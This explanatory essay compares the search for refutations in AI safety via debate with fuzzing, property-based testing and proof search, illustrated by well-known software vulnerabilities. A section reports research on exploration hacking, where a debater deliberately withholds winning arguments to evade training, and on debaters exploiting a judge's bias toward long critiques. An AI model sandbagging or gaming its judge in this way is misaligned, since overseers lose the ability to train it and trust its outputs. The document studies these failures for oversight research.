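# What fuzzing and automated theorem proving show about finding refutations in AI debate

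## AI debate and the search for counterexamples

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AI systems argue over the answer in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, and training rewards whichever debater the judge sides with. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. It is a form of what researchers now call scalable oversight, which covers ways for a weaker supervisor to give accurate feedback to a stronger system. Proponents hope that a debater who says something false will lose, because the other debater will show the judge what is wrong with it.

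The hope that AI debate will expose falsehoods depends on the opposing debater searching through all the things it could say for a reply that exposes the falsehood, if there is one. Software testers and the builders of automated theorem provers have worked on similar search problems for decades. They have seen many large searches find nothing even though a counterexample (a concrete case that shows a general claim to be false) existed.

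### How the debate game works

A game begins with a question that both debaters see. Each states an answer, and the two answers may agree. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to some limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

Irving and colleagues illustrate AI debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they don't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full list of considerations about beaches, prices and weather,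 because a debate follows only one line through a very large tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues propose that one line between strong debaters is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is probably better by seeing who wins a single game.

The central claim of the 2018 paper is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say this is an empirical question, and that the claim may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, lying is a bad strategy because the opponent can win by refuting the lie. The opponent's failure to refute a statement is then evidence that the statement is true. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the original approach as letting the judge treat one debater's inability to refute the other's argument as reliable proof of the other's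 position.

Developers can now train large models this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one Gemini model play both a solver of competition-style mathematics problems and a critic who attacks the solutions, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. When they trained the solver without a critic, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, an improvement that closes about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. These results are encouraging for debate, but they are averages, so the critic could still miss many errors.

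### What has to be true for silence to mean anything

Getting from "the opponent did not refute it" to "it is true" takes three premises:

1. Existence: every false claim has a refutation that the judge could follow.
2. Search: the opponent finds it.
3. Recognition: the judge, on seeing the refutation, recognises it as one.

This section is about the search premise, though the other two are far from safe. On the existence of a refutation, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that misleading arguments may allow a compelling lie to beat the correct answer, and Irving and colleagues worry about conclusions that rest on many strands of evidence at once, because a debate explores only one. On recognition, a judge can reject a sound refutation or accept an unsound one. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer critiques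 and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long text. Kenton and colleagues think this sort of exploitation is probably the default unless the designers restrict the players. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues list three roughly parallel assumptions and concede that nobody yet knows how to secure the one about search.

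The theory in the 2018 paper makes the search premise true by assumption. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H, which outputs 1 for Alice or 0 for Bob, and they allow the debaters unlimited computation. In a debate of two moves about a question q, Alice makes a statement x and Bob replies with y. Alice can win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if she has some statement that survives every possible reply. A Bob with unlimited computation has a refutation in hand whenever there is one, so "a refutation exists" and "Bob finds it" come to the same thing. With more moves the game can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question.

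One of the paper's examples shows how much depends on that assumption. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number, far too many for the judge to count. She also states how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Each round halves the range, so any false total has a refutation that the judge can follow, and it takes only about 200 rounds even when the upper limit is 200 binary digits long.

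But Bob has to know which half is wrong. Suppose that Alice can count primes over ranges too large for Bob. She can put the whole error into one half, and then Bob can only guess. He will guess right ten times in a row about once in 1,024 games, even though a refutation exists in every game. Irving and colleagues recognise the general danger that a much stronger Alice may lie in ways Bob cannot refute, and they propose having the same network play both sides. That makes the debaters equally strong, but it doesn't make either of them good at searching for errors, and two copies of one network may well have the same blind spots.

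The paper's one experiment also uses a setting where search is easy. Two players see an image of a handwritten digit and the judge does not. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels, six in all. The judge, an image classifier, is right 59.4% of the time when the six pixels are random and 88.9% of the time when the players choose them. The players choose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge. This is decent evidence that good honest moves exist in that game and that the judge responds to them. But the players choose only among the nonzero pixels of one small image, while a debater using natural language has far too many possible statements to search as thoroughly.

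### Existing, reachable, reached

It is easy to run together three questions about a refutation. Does one exist? Could a feasible search reach it? Did this particular search reach it? The answers can come apart, and a little arithmetic shows how. If each try has an independent chance p of producing a refutation, then the chance that n tries all miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Even when a counterexample exists, p can be zero if the searcher never produces a candidate of the right kind.

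*When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, includes a toy code-breaking problem in which a searcher must guess a key of three capital letters. There are only 17,576 possible keys, so random guessing will find the right one before long. But after 17,576 random guesses there is still a 37% chance of having missed it, so a searcher can easily miss something well within reach. If the key is twice as long, there are about 309 million possibilities, and the same number of guesses succeeds roughly once in 17,576 runs. Whether that key is reachable depends on how many more guesses the searcher can make. A searcher who tries only lower-case letters will never find the key, however many guesses they make.

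Debate works only if the answer to the last question is yes for the particular debate the judge is reading. Theoretical results usually address the first question and sometimes the second.

### Exploration failure and exploration hacking

A trained debater differs from a random guesser because training changes what it tries. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An objection that the model never produces earns no reward, so training can't reinforce it. Exploration failure occurs when a trained debater doesn't try a winning move that exists, whatever the cause.

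Many of the reasons a debater might miss a winning objection are mundane. The current model may be very unlikely to generate the objection, or it may have lost a skill it once had. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest and lose the ability to point out lies for lack of practice, and then one of them wins for a while by lying again.

A more worrying cause is exploration hacking, in which the model deliberately avoids a rewarded move so that training does not reinforce it. A debater might hold back a good counterargument to keep people from learning that it works. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines the behaviour formally by two conditions. First, on some non-negligible part of the training questions, the model produces the desired behaviour with extremely low probability. Second, the model has the latent ability to produce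 that behaviour, which might show up if the experimenter rewords the prompt or slightly changes the model's weights. The second condition separates exploration hacking from incapacity. The definition describes the strategic element in words, outside the two conditions, so the conditions alone would also fit a model that under-explores by accident.

When no refutation appears, a judge who sees only the transcript cannot tell whether the claim is true, the debater accidentally failed to explore, or the debater was exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues note that when a model avoids the high-reward region completely, the reward curve stays flat and the training run seems to have failed. An accidental failure can also be mistaken for a deliberate one. In debate experiments published in September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues saw deliberate-looking underperformance on one topic survive training,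 but traced most of it to a failure of generalisation, because the debaters were rather bad at following their instruction to underperform.

### Fuzzing, property-based testing and proof search

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. Suppose a program sets aside room for a line of 80 characters, never checks the length of what it reads, and crashes on anything longer. A fuzzer that sends random strings of up to 1,000 characters will crash it almost at once, but one that never sends more than 50 will never crash it. Early experiments were about this simple. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed unusual input to almost 90 standard programs on each of six versions of the UNIX operating system, and made between 24% and 33% of them crash or hang. By 2018 Google's fuzzing service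 was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day, according to Böhme (2018) in *STADS*, a paper on what testers may conclude from a fuzzing run. Böhme contrasts fuzzers with verifiers, which are tools that try to prove a property for all inputs. If a verifier finishes without finding a counterexample, none exists, whereas a program may still have a bug after a fuzzer has run for a year and found nothing.

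In property-based testing, a programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs in search of one that violates it. The method can therefore catch code that gives wrong answers without crashing. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), the paper that popularised the method, uses the example of reversing lists. Reversing two joined lists should give the reverse of the second list followed by the reverse of the first. If the programmer writes the property with these in the wrong order, the tool can refute it with its first test, the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. Joining and reversing them gives [1, −2, 2], but under the mistaken property the result would be [2, 1, −2]. Language models can now write the properties too. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), a model read the code of 100 Python packages, proposed properties and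 tested them. One of the bugs it found was in a function in the numerical library NumPy, which sometimes returned negative numbers where only non-negative ones make sense.

To prove a statement, one kind of automated theorem prover adds the statement's negation to the other assumptions and searches for a derivation of a contradiction. Logicians call that derivation a refutation, whereas in debate the word means a statement that shows the judge a flaw in the opponent's argument. The prover works on clauses, which are lists of basic statements or their negations, at least one of which must be true. For example, one clause might be "x is safe", which holds for every x, and another "b is not safe". Setting x to b makes the two contradict each other, so they cancel and leave an empty clause, which is a contradiction because it contains nothing that could be true.

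Real problems start from many more clauses. Teaching slides from Harvey Mudd College describe how the prover adds each new clause to the set, where it can combine with the others. The set grows quickly, and according to lecture notes for Temple University's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, most of the prover's time goes into steps that contribute nothing to the final proof. A common response is to try short clauses first, because they are closer to the empty clause.

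### The common structure

All of these searches have a space of candidates, a way of choosing which to try, a check on each result and a limit on effort. The check, called the oracle, decides whether a tried input is a counterexample. In fuzzing, it can be as simple as detecting a crash. The search distribution is the probability of the searcher producing each possible candidate, and it matters more than newcomers tend to expect. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an item into a sorted list, and it passed all 100 tests, but 43% of the test lists were empty. In a similar run, only 19 of the 100 lists had more than one element. They point out that it's easy to write a faulty insertion function that works on lists of at most one element. A hundred passes with inputs like these are therefore weaker evidence against such a fault than they may seem.

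In the code-breaking toy example, success also depended on how the guesses were chosen. Random guessing recovered the keys of 3 messages in 100,000 attempts. A strategy that first tried the keys most common in earlier messages recovered 23, with the same key space, check and number of attempts.

Debate seems to have the same parts:

| Part | Fuzzing | Property-based testing | Proof search | Debate |
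|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Program inputs | Values to plug into the property | Derivable clauses | Objections |
| Search distribution | Input generator | Test-data generator | Rule for picking clauses to combine | The model's probabilities over statements |
| Oracle | Crash or hang detector | The stated property | Check for the empty clause | The judge |
| Budget | Machine time | Number of tests | Time and memory | Training and inference compute |

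Some entries in the table fit better than others. Many theorem provers pick clauses by a fixed rule, so "distribution" only loosely describes the order in which they try things. The two kinds of compute in the debate column also have different effects, since training reshapes the distribution, while extra inference compute lets the debater consider more candidates drawn from it. Long critiques swayed Kenton and colleagues' judge, but a check for an empty clause can't be swayed in a comparable way. A dishonest debater also chooses its argument, unlike a program, which does not choose its bugs. The table is therefore a set of hypotheses about debate, which the following cases test.

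## Coverage: what it measures and which bugs it misses

When a fuzzer has run for a week and found nothing, testers usually judge how thorough the search has been by its coverage, which is the share of the program's parts that the tests have run at least once. The number of inputs is a poor guide, because a million inputs may all make the program do the same thing. Many fuzzers also use coverage to choose what to try next. As Liyanage, Lee and colleagues explain in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024), they keep any input that runs new code and make random changes to it, since the variants may run more new code. A tester might end the search when new coverage becomes rare, say fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes, because the discovery probability (the chance that the next input shows anything new) is then low. But to judge whether bugs remain, the tester also needs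 to know how closely coverage is related to finding bugs.

### Lines, branches and paths

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes they have produced, so to cover an if statement fully, the tests have to make its condition both true and false. Path coverage is the share of complete routes through the program that they have followed, so two runs that combine the same outcomes in different ways count separately.

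The following five lines, in the programming language Python, split a restaurant bill between Ann and Ben, either of whom may have left without paying:

```
def share(bill, ann_left, ben_left):
    people = 2
    if ann_left: people = people - 1
    if ben_left: people = people - 1
    return bill / people
```

Suppose a programmer writes two tests. In one, Ann has left and Ben pays the whole bill. In the other, Ben has left and Ann pays. Together the tests run every line, and each condition is true once and false once, so line coverage and branch coverage are both 100%. The program gives the right answer both times. But if both have left, the program divides by the number of people, which is zero, and crashes.

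Path coverage would have shown the gap, since there are four routes through the program and the tests took only two. But the number of routes doubles with every independent decision. Thirty decisions give more than a billion routes, and a loop that can repeat any number of times gives infinitely many. Even full path coverage can miss a bug. A program that only divides a bill by a number the user types in has one path, and a test that enters 2 covers it but misses the crash that happens when someone enters 0.

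### Reaching a bug is only the first step

Ammann and Offutt's textbook *Introduction to Software Testing* (2016) describes what has to happen for a test to find a bug, in what testers call the reach-infect-propagate-reveal model:

1. Reach: the test runs the faulty code.
2. Infect: the fault puts the program into a wrong state, such as a wrong number in memory.
3. Propagate: the wrong state affects the program's output or behaviour.
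4. Reveal: the tester, or an automatic check, notices that something is wrong.

A programmer who means to double a number might type x + 2 instead of x × 2. A test with x = 2 reaches the fault but gives the correct result, 4. A test with x = 3 infects the program's state, which now holds 5 instead of 6. If the program then only checks whether the number is positive, the error doesn't propagate. If it prints the 5, the error propagates to the output, but a fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss it because it has no oracle for wrong answers.

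The chance that a single test finds the bug is therefore a product:

P(find) = P(reach) × P(infect | reach) × P(propagate | infect) × P(reveal | propagate),

where each factor after the first is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Coverage records only whether the first step has ever happened. In the bill-splitting program every test reaches the faulty division, so the first factor is 1, and everything depends on whether a test makes both people leave.

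### Five million runs of a faulty line

FFmpeg is free software for encoding and decoding audio and video, and many other programs depend on it. Google (2014) reported on its security blog that it had been fuzzing FFmpeg continuously for two years, at first on about 500 processor cores and later on 2,000, with sample files that improved overall coverage. Throughout that time, FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a popular video format, contained a vulnerability that went unnoticed until 2026, when Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the vulnerability works.

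H.264 divides each video frame into slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels called macroblocks. To smooth the edges between blocks, the decoder sometimes needs a neighbouring block's pixels, but only if that neighbour is in the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table with the slice number of every block. Each entry has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535. Before decoding starts, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535, which is meant to stand for "no slice here".

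The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. Real videos use a handful of slices per frame, so the counter stays far below 65,535. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, the last of which is numbered 65,535. When the decoder compares that number with the entry for a neighbour that doesn't exist, the two match, so it treats the neighbour as real, writes to memory it should not touch, and crashes.

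The mistake of using 65,535 as a marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical, because an attacker can use it to write only a few bytes and would probably struggle to do more than crash the program. It is still a remarkable case for coverage, because automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a programme for finding flaws in important software.

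In the terms of the four-step model, testers had no trouble reaching the fault, and they had a good way to reveal it in AddressSanitizer, a standard tool that detects writes to the wrong part of memory. But they lacked an input that infected the program's state. In a well-formed frame, where slices don't overlap, 65,536 slices need at least 65,536 macroblocks, which in a square image means 4,096 pixels on each side. Each slice also needs a few bytes, so the file would be hundreds of kilobytes. A fuzzer that makes random changes to ordinary videos is extremely unlikely to produce such a file.

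The five million runs were probably far from independent chances to find the bug. If they had been independent, each with a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it, the probability of at least one success would have been over 99%. But if the decoder runs the line once for each macroblock, a single high-definition frame accounts for 8,160 runs, and about 600 such frames would be enough to reach five million. None of those runs could trigger the bug if all the frames had only a few slices.

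### Two ordinary steps in an impossible combination

Carlini and colleagues also describe a 27-year-old bug that the same model found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The bug is in the code for TCP, the protocol for sending data reliably over the internet. The receiver acknowledges the bytes that arrive so that the sender knows what to resend. In 1998 OpenBSD added selective acknowledgement, or SACK, which lets the receiver acknowledge a later range of bytes even when earlier ones are missing. The sender keeps a list of the gaps, deleting a gap when a new acknowledgement fills it and adding any newly revealed gap to the end.

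The bug appears when one acknowledgement deletes the only gap on the list and also adds a new one. The code then tries to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer exists, and the machine crashes. This requires the acknowledged range to start at or before the beginning of the deleted gap, and also after the highest byte acknowledged so far. The gap lies before that highest byte, so no number seems able to meet both conditions.

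But TCP numbers its bytes with 32 bits, so the numbering wraps round to zero after about 4.3 billion, as hours do on a clock. Half past six is both five and a half hours before twelve and five and a half hours after one. Similarly, an attacker can send a starting number about halfway round from the real ones, and the code's comparisons will place it both before the gap and after the highest acknowledged byte. OpenBSD should have rejected such a number, but it checked only the end of the range, not the start.

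Ordinary traffic can make OpenBSD delete gaps and add gaps, so tests could run all of this code without causing a crash. Tests could also run all of the bill-splitting program without a crash, because each person could leave safely as long as the other stayed. OpenBSD's fault was much harder to trigger because it also depended on a missing check and a number that no computer following the protocol would send.

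Even a model that could read the code and reason about it needed an extensive search to find the SACK bug. The researchers ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and it also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the SACK bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, found a bug in CGIF, a library for GIF images, that was similarly hard to detect. The library's code relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. The compression method builds a table of patterns that have already appeared, and when the table is full it adds a "clear" symbol to the output. With the right input, the compressed data can become larger than the original and overflow the space reserved for it. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, who described the bug in February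 2026, point out that it could remain hidden even if tests covered every line and branch, because triggering it takes a very specific sequence of operations.

### Inputs that were too short or always the same

Some long-lived bugs can be triggered by less contrived inputs. EDK II is open-source code for firmware, the software that runs first when a computer starts. It is the basis of most server firmware, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026). AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found a bug in the part of EDK II that lets a computer start up over a network. An attacker who can reach the computer while it starts can use the bug to run code before the operating system loads. The faulty code dates back to April 2008, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

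An error message longer than 504 bytes triggers the flaw. The firmware copies incoming error messages into a 504-byte buffer, and *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) describes two mistakes in the copying loop. If 500 bytes have already arrived and the next piece is 100 bytes long, only 4 more bytes fit, but the loop copies 96, the size of the excess. After each piece, the loop also moves forward by the total length so far instead of the length of that piece.

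Maintainers had revised this code four times, auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. In January 2024, researchers also disclosed nine other bugs in the same networking package, according to The Hacker News. Faisal says Anthropic's model found the bug by examining the case of an abnormally large error message, which human reviewers tend to overlook. Thinking of that case doesn't seem to need much ingenuity, and a fuzzer that sent long messages to this loop would probably have found the bug too.

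Ormandy (2021), a security researcher at Google's Project Zero, tried to explain how years of fuzzing had missed a simple bug he found in NSS, the cryptography library of Firefox's maker, Mozilla. When NSS checked a digital signature, it copied the signature into a space of 2,048 bytes without checking that it would fit. A longer signature overwrote whatever came next in memory, including information about which code to run. A few kilobytes of the letter A were enough to trigger the bug. The original mistake dated from 2003 and had been exploitable since 2012.

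Mozilla had done the things that security experts recommend. It had a strong security team and an extensive set of tests, and both it and Google fuzzed the library. A commercial tool that looks for faults by analysing source code had monitored NSS since at least 2008. The tests covered the vulnerable code well, and AddressSanitizer would have caught the overflow easily. Ormandy gives three reasons why nobody found it:

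- The harnesses (the small programs that feed inputs to the code under test) tested each component separately. One of them generated objects of the kind that could have triggered the bug, but it threw them away without ever using them to check a signature.
- The fuzzers limited inputs to 10,000 bytes, although NSS itself had no such limit.
- The coverage report combined the results of all the fuzzers. Some of them ran the code for checking certificates, but always with the same fixed certificates, so they could never produce a signature that was too long.

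The size limit was probably the least important of these, because the signature in Ormandy's demonstration is 2,076 bytes long, and a certificate containing it and a key of the same size would fit within 10,000 bytes. The combined coverage report could mislead a tester even if every figure in it was correct. One fuzzer could vary certificates but never checked their signatures, while another checked signatures but could not vary the certificates. Adding up their coverage made signature checking look thoroughly tested, although no fuzzer could generate the input needed to trigger the bug. Ormandy therefore recommended reporting coverage separately for each fuzzer.

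He also gives an example of how coverage can lead a fuzzer to discard a useful input. Suppose a command called "foo" fills a block of memory and lets the user choose how many bytes to write, so choosing too many causes an overflow. A second command, "bar", calls the same code but always supplies a safe number. Any input that uses "bar" runs all the code in "foo" and some more. A fuzzer that judges inputs only by the code they run may therefore keep the "bar" input and drop the "foo" input as redundant, although only "foo" can trigger the bug.

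The fuzzer that found the NSS bug avoided this problem by also recording which functions had called which. Ormandy did not take the discovery as proof that his method was better, since he saw no reason why even rudimentary fuzzing couldn't have found the bug earlier.

### Code that no test has run

Coverage is much more useful for showing which code a search has not reached. If no test has run a line, no test can have triggered a bug in it, so a clean result is no evidence about that line. A tester can conclude this without knowing anything about the bug.

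Low coverage explains some of the bugs that survive in software people assume is well tested. Morales (2025), of GitHub Security Lab, discusses several in *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. He found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a framework for playing audio and video, after it had spent about seven years in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which covered about 19% of its code. He argues that continuous fuzzing still needs people to check coverage and write new harnesses, and that enrolling a project can give its developers a false sense of security.

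Morales also describes gaps that a project's own coverage figure may not show. The fuzzers for Poppler, a PDF library, did not test a separate library that some document viewers that use Poppler also depend on, and that library had a serious vulnerability. In Exiv2, which reads and writes photo metadata, new bugs turned up in the code for writing, whereas people who fuzz media software tend to concentrate on reading. The coverage percentage depends on what testers include in the total, so a library they leave out doesn't lower it.

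Tests also run some code only rarely. In OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, Claude Opus 4.6 found an overflow on a line that fuzzers seldom ran because an input had to meet many conditions to reach it. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues report that the model first tried fuzzing and then manual analysis, without success. It then searched the code for functions that programmers often use unsafely, and found several calls to them in a row with no adequate check on the total length. A report that marks each line only as covered or not would mark this line the same as one that fuzzers had run five million times, so the number of runs is worth recording too.

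### Does more coverage mean more bugs found?

The cases so far can't show how often tests reach a bug and still miss it, because they include only bugs that someone eventually found and thought worth publicising. Several also come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its models succeed where older tools failed. Broader studies have compared coverage with bug finding across many tests and programs.

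Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They made 31,000 test suites by randomly sampling the developers' tests. They used mutation testing to measure how well each suite found faults. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. A suite that can tell more of these copies apart from the original is likely to be better at catching real mistakes.

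Suites with higher coverage detected more of the changes, but much of this was because they contained more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, based on decisions and the conditions within them, predicted fault detection no better than counting the statements that had run. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for identifying under-tested parts of a program but is a poor target.

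The conclusion is reasonable, but the method has limits. Small artificial changes may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. Random suites of the same size also tend to have similar coverage, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Adding tests is one of the main ways developers raise coverage, so holding the number of tests fixed removes part of the benefit they hope to get.

In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers for 23 hours on each of 24 programs and recorded the coverage and the bugs found. Fuzzers that covered more code also tended to find more bugs, and the correlation was very strong. But the ranking of fuzzers by coverage did not agree strongly with the ranking by bugs found, so the fuzzer that covered the most code was not necessarily the best at finding bugs.

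These results can both be true. Suppose two fuzzers each find more bugs as they cover more code, but fuzzer A finishes with 10,000 branches covered and eight bugs found, while fuzzer B finishes with 9,000 branches and nine bugs. Coverage and bugs found are strongly correlated within each run, but ranking the fuzzers by coverage would put A first even though B found more bugs. A tester can reasonably take rising coverage as a sign that a fuzzer is making progress, but choosing between two good fuzzers by a small difference in coverage is riskier.

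### What coverage could mean in a debate

Anyone measuring coverage in a debate would first have to decide what to count. A program comes with lines and branches, whereas people could divide the same argument into five steps or fifty. If the debaters can agree on a division, the simplest measure is the share of sub-claims that the opponent has challenged, which resembles line coverage. Another is the share of known kinds of objection that the opponent has tried, such as pointing out false premises, ambiguous words or overlooked alternatives. A third is the share of combinations of premises that the opponent has examined, which is closer to path coverage.

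Challenging every step is not enough. Suppose that a debater argues that a town can afford its disasters:

1. The town has a reserve of $1 million, and a flood would cost at most $700,000, so the reserve can pay for a flood.
2. A wildfire would cost at most $600,000, so the reserve can pay for a wildfire.
3. The town faces no other kind of disaster, and never more than one flood and one wildfire a year.
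4. Therefore the reserve can pay for any disasters that happen this year.

The opponent asks whether floods could cost more than $700,000, and the debater produces reliable records showing that they couldn't. The estimate for wildfires holds up equally well. The opponent then asks about earthquakes, which don't occur in the region, and whether the town can get at the money quickly, which it can. The opponent has now challenged every step and lost every exchange, but the argument is still wrong. Steps 1 and 2 are each true, but they rely on the same money, and a flood and a wildfire in the same year could cost $1.3 million.

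This is the same problem as the bill-splitting bug, because the opponent tests one disaster at a time. An opponent who considered the steps in pairs would be more likely to notice the problem. An argument with 20 steps has 190 pairs, which a debater might manage to check, but it has 1,140 groups of three and over a million groups of any size. Even checking the right pair may not be enough. The opponent could ask whether steps 1 and 2 are consistent, be told correctly that they are, and move on without thinking of a year with both disasters. In the four-step model, that question reaches the flaw without infecting anything. The opponent still has to think of the case in which the argument fails, show that the failure affects the conclusion, and get the judge to see it.

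Counting kinds of objection has a different weakness because someone has to write the list. The opponent will probably find the flaw in the town's argument if "spending the same money twice" is on it. Otherwise, the opponent can try everything on the list and get a perfect score without finding the flaw. Similarly, the NSS fuzzers covered the signature code without ever varying the signature.

Ormandy's advice about separate reports seems to apply to debate too. Suppose one debater is good at questioning statistics but never questions definitions, and another does the opposite. Their combined coverage across many debates may suggest that both kinds of objection were tried on every sort of argument. But the judge in a particular debate hears only one of these debaters, and the combined figure could hide that this debater would never have raised the objection that mattered.

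In one respect, coverage is harder to measure in a debate than in a program. A fuzzer can record every line that runs, but a debate transcript contains only the objections a debater chose to make. When a step goes unchallenged, the judge cannot tell whether the debater checked it and found nothing wrong or never considered it. An unchallenged step is therefore weaker evidence of a gap in the search than a line of code that has never run.

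Rewarding debaters for coverage would probably make the measure less useful, because they could earn the reward with a token challenge to every step. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments favoured long critiques over good ones. It would be safer to give the judge a list of the steps and combinations that nobody has discussed, so it can ask about them before reaching a verdict.

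## Search guidance: how heuristics find rare cases and create blind spots

Testers use coverage to measure a search, and many fuzzers also use it to guide the search. Without guidance, a fuzzer would have almost no chance of finding many rare bugs. But the probabilities of all the inputs add up to one, so making some inputs more likely makes others less likely. A rule that helps a fuzzer find one bug faster can therefore make another practically impossible to find.

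### The coverage-guided loop

American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, made this kind of steering popular. It starts with a few sample inputs and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a saved input.
2. Mutate it, for example by flipping some bits, deleting a block of bytes or splicing in part of another input.
3. Run the program on the result and record which branches it takes.
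4. Save the new input if it reached new code, and otherwise discard it.

In *Find Unexpected Test Inputs with Fuzz for Pest*, Lyn Fatt (2026) gives the example of a program that checks for an opening bracket before it reads the rest of a string. Many random strings fail that check. When one passes, the fuzzer saves it and makes variants of it. Many of these still have the bracket, so they test the code behind the check.

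The fuzzer must also set how many variants to make from each saved input. This number is called the input's energy, and the rule that sets it is called a power schedule. AFL gives more energy to inputs that run quickly and cover a lot of code. But most variants take the same few routes through the program, such as the one that rejects a malformed file. In 2016 Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury released AFLFast, a version of AFL that gives more energy to inputs that take rare routes and less to inputs that take common ones. In 24-hour tests, AFLFast exposed six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL missed.

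Each saved input changes what the fuzzer is likely to try next. Liyanage and colleagues identify this as a problem for statistical estimates of the fuzzer's progress.

### Guessing a magic number

Many file formats begin with a fixed value, known as a magic number, that identifies the format. Suppose a program checks for a four-byte magic number and has a bug that crashes it soon after the check. Four bytes (32 bits) have 2³² possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses blindly will pass the check about once in 4.3 billion tries. At 10,000 runs a second, that takes about five days on average.

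Now suppose that the program compares one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. An input with the right first byte gets as far as the second comparison, which is new code, so a coverage-guided fuzzer saves it. From then on the fuzzer only has to find the second byte, then the third and the fourth. Each has 256 possible values, so the whole search takes about

256 + 256 + 256 + 256 = 1,024 tries

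instead of 256 × 256 × 256 × 256. That is a tenth of a second's work. The calculation assumes that the fuzzer always changes the right byte. If it picks one of the four at random each time, it needs about 4,100 tries, which is still less than half a second.

The advantage grows quickly with the length of the magic number. With eight bytes, blind guessing would take about 58 million years, while the guided search would need only twice as many tries as before.

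### When getting closer gives no signal

Guidance worked in that example because the program ran new code after each correct byte. Many programs instead compare all four bytes in a single operation. An input with three correct bytes then takes the same branch as one with none, so the fuzzer can't detect partial matches and the search takes five days again. Some fuzzers avoid this problem by splitting the comparison into single bytes. Others record the value that the program compares the input against and copy it into the input.

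Checksums are harder for a fuzzer to get past. A checksum is a number calculated from the rest of a file, which a program uses to detect damage. If the fuzzer changes one byte of the file, the stored checksum will almost certainly be wrong and the program will reject the file. A nearly correct checksum gets no further than a random one. Testers often switch the check off, but they have to know it is there to do so.

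The signal can also disappear partway through a bug. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* (2026), an article about combining language models with fuzzers, describes an example in Little CMS, a widely used library for managing colour. When the library prepares to convert an image, it checks that two descriptions of the image use the same colour model. Normally this means they also agree on the number of channels, the separate values stored for each pixel. But a wildcard setting skips the comparison, so an attacker can supply a format with 13 channels where the library expects one.

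At that point the library only stores the mismatched numbers, so nothing visible happens. Later, another function reads 13 values from a space meant for a single four-byte pixel. In the reach-infect-propagate-reveal model, the program is infected long before the error propagates. The fuzzer gets no new coverage when the numbers first disagree, so it stops building on those inputs before reaching the crash.

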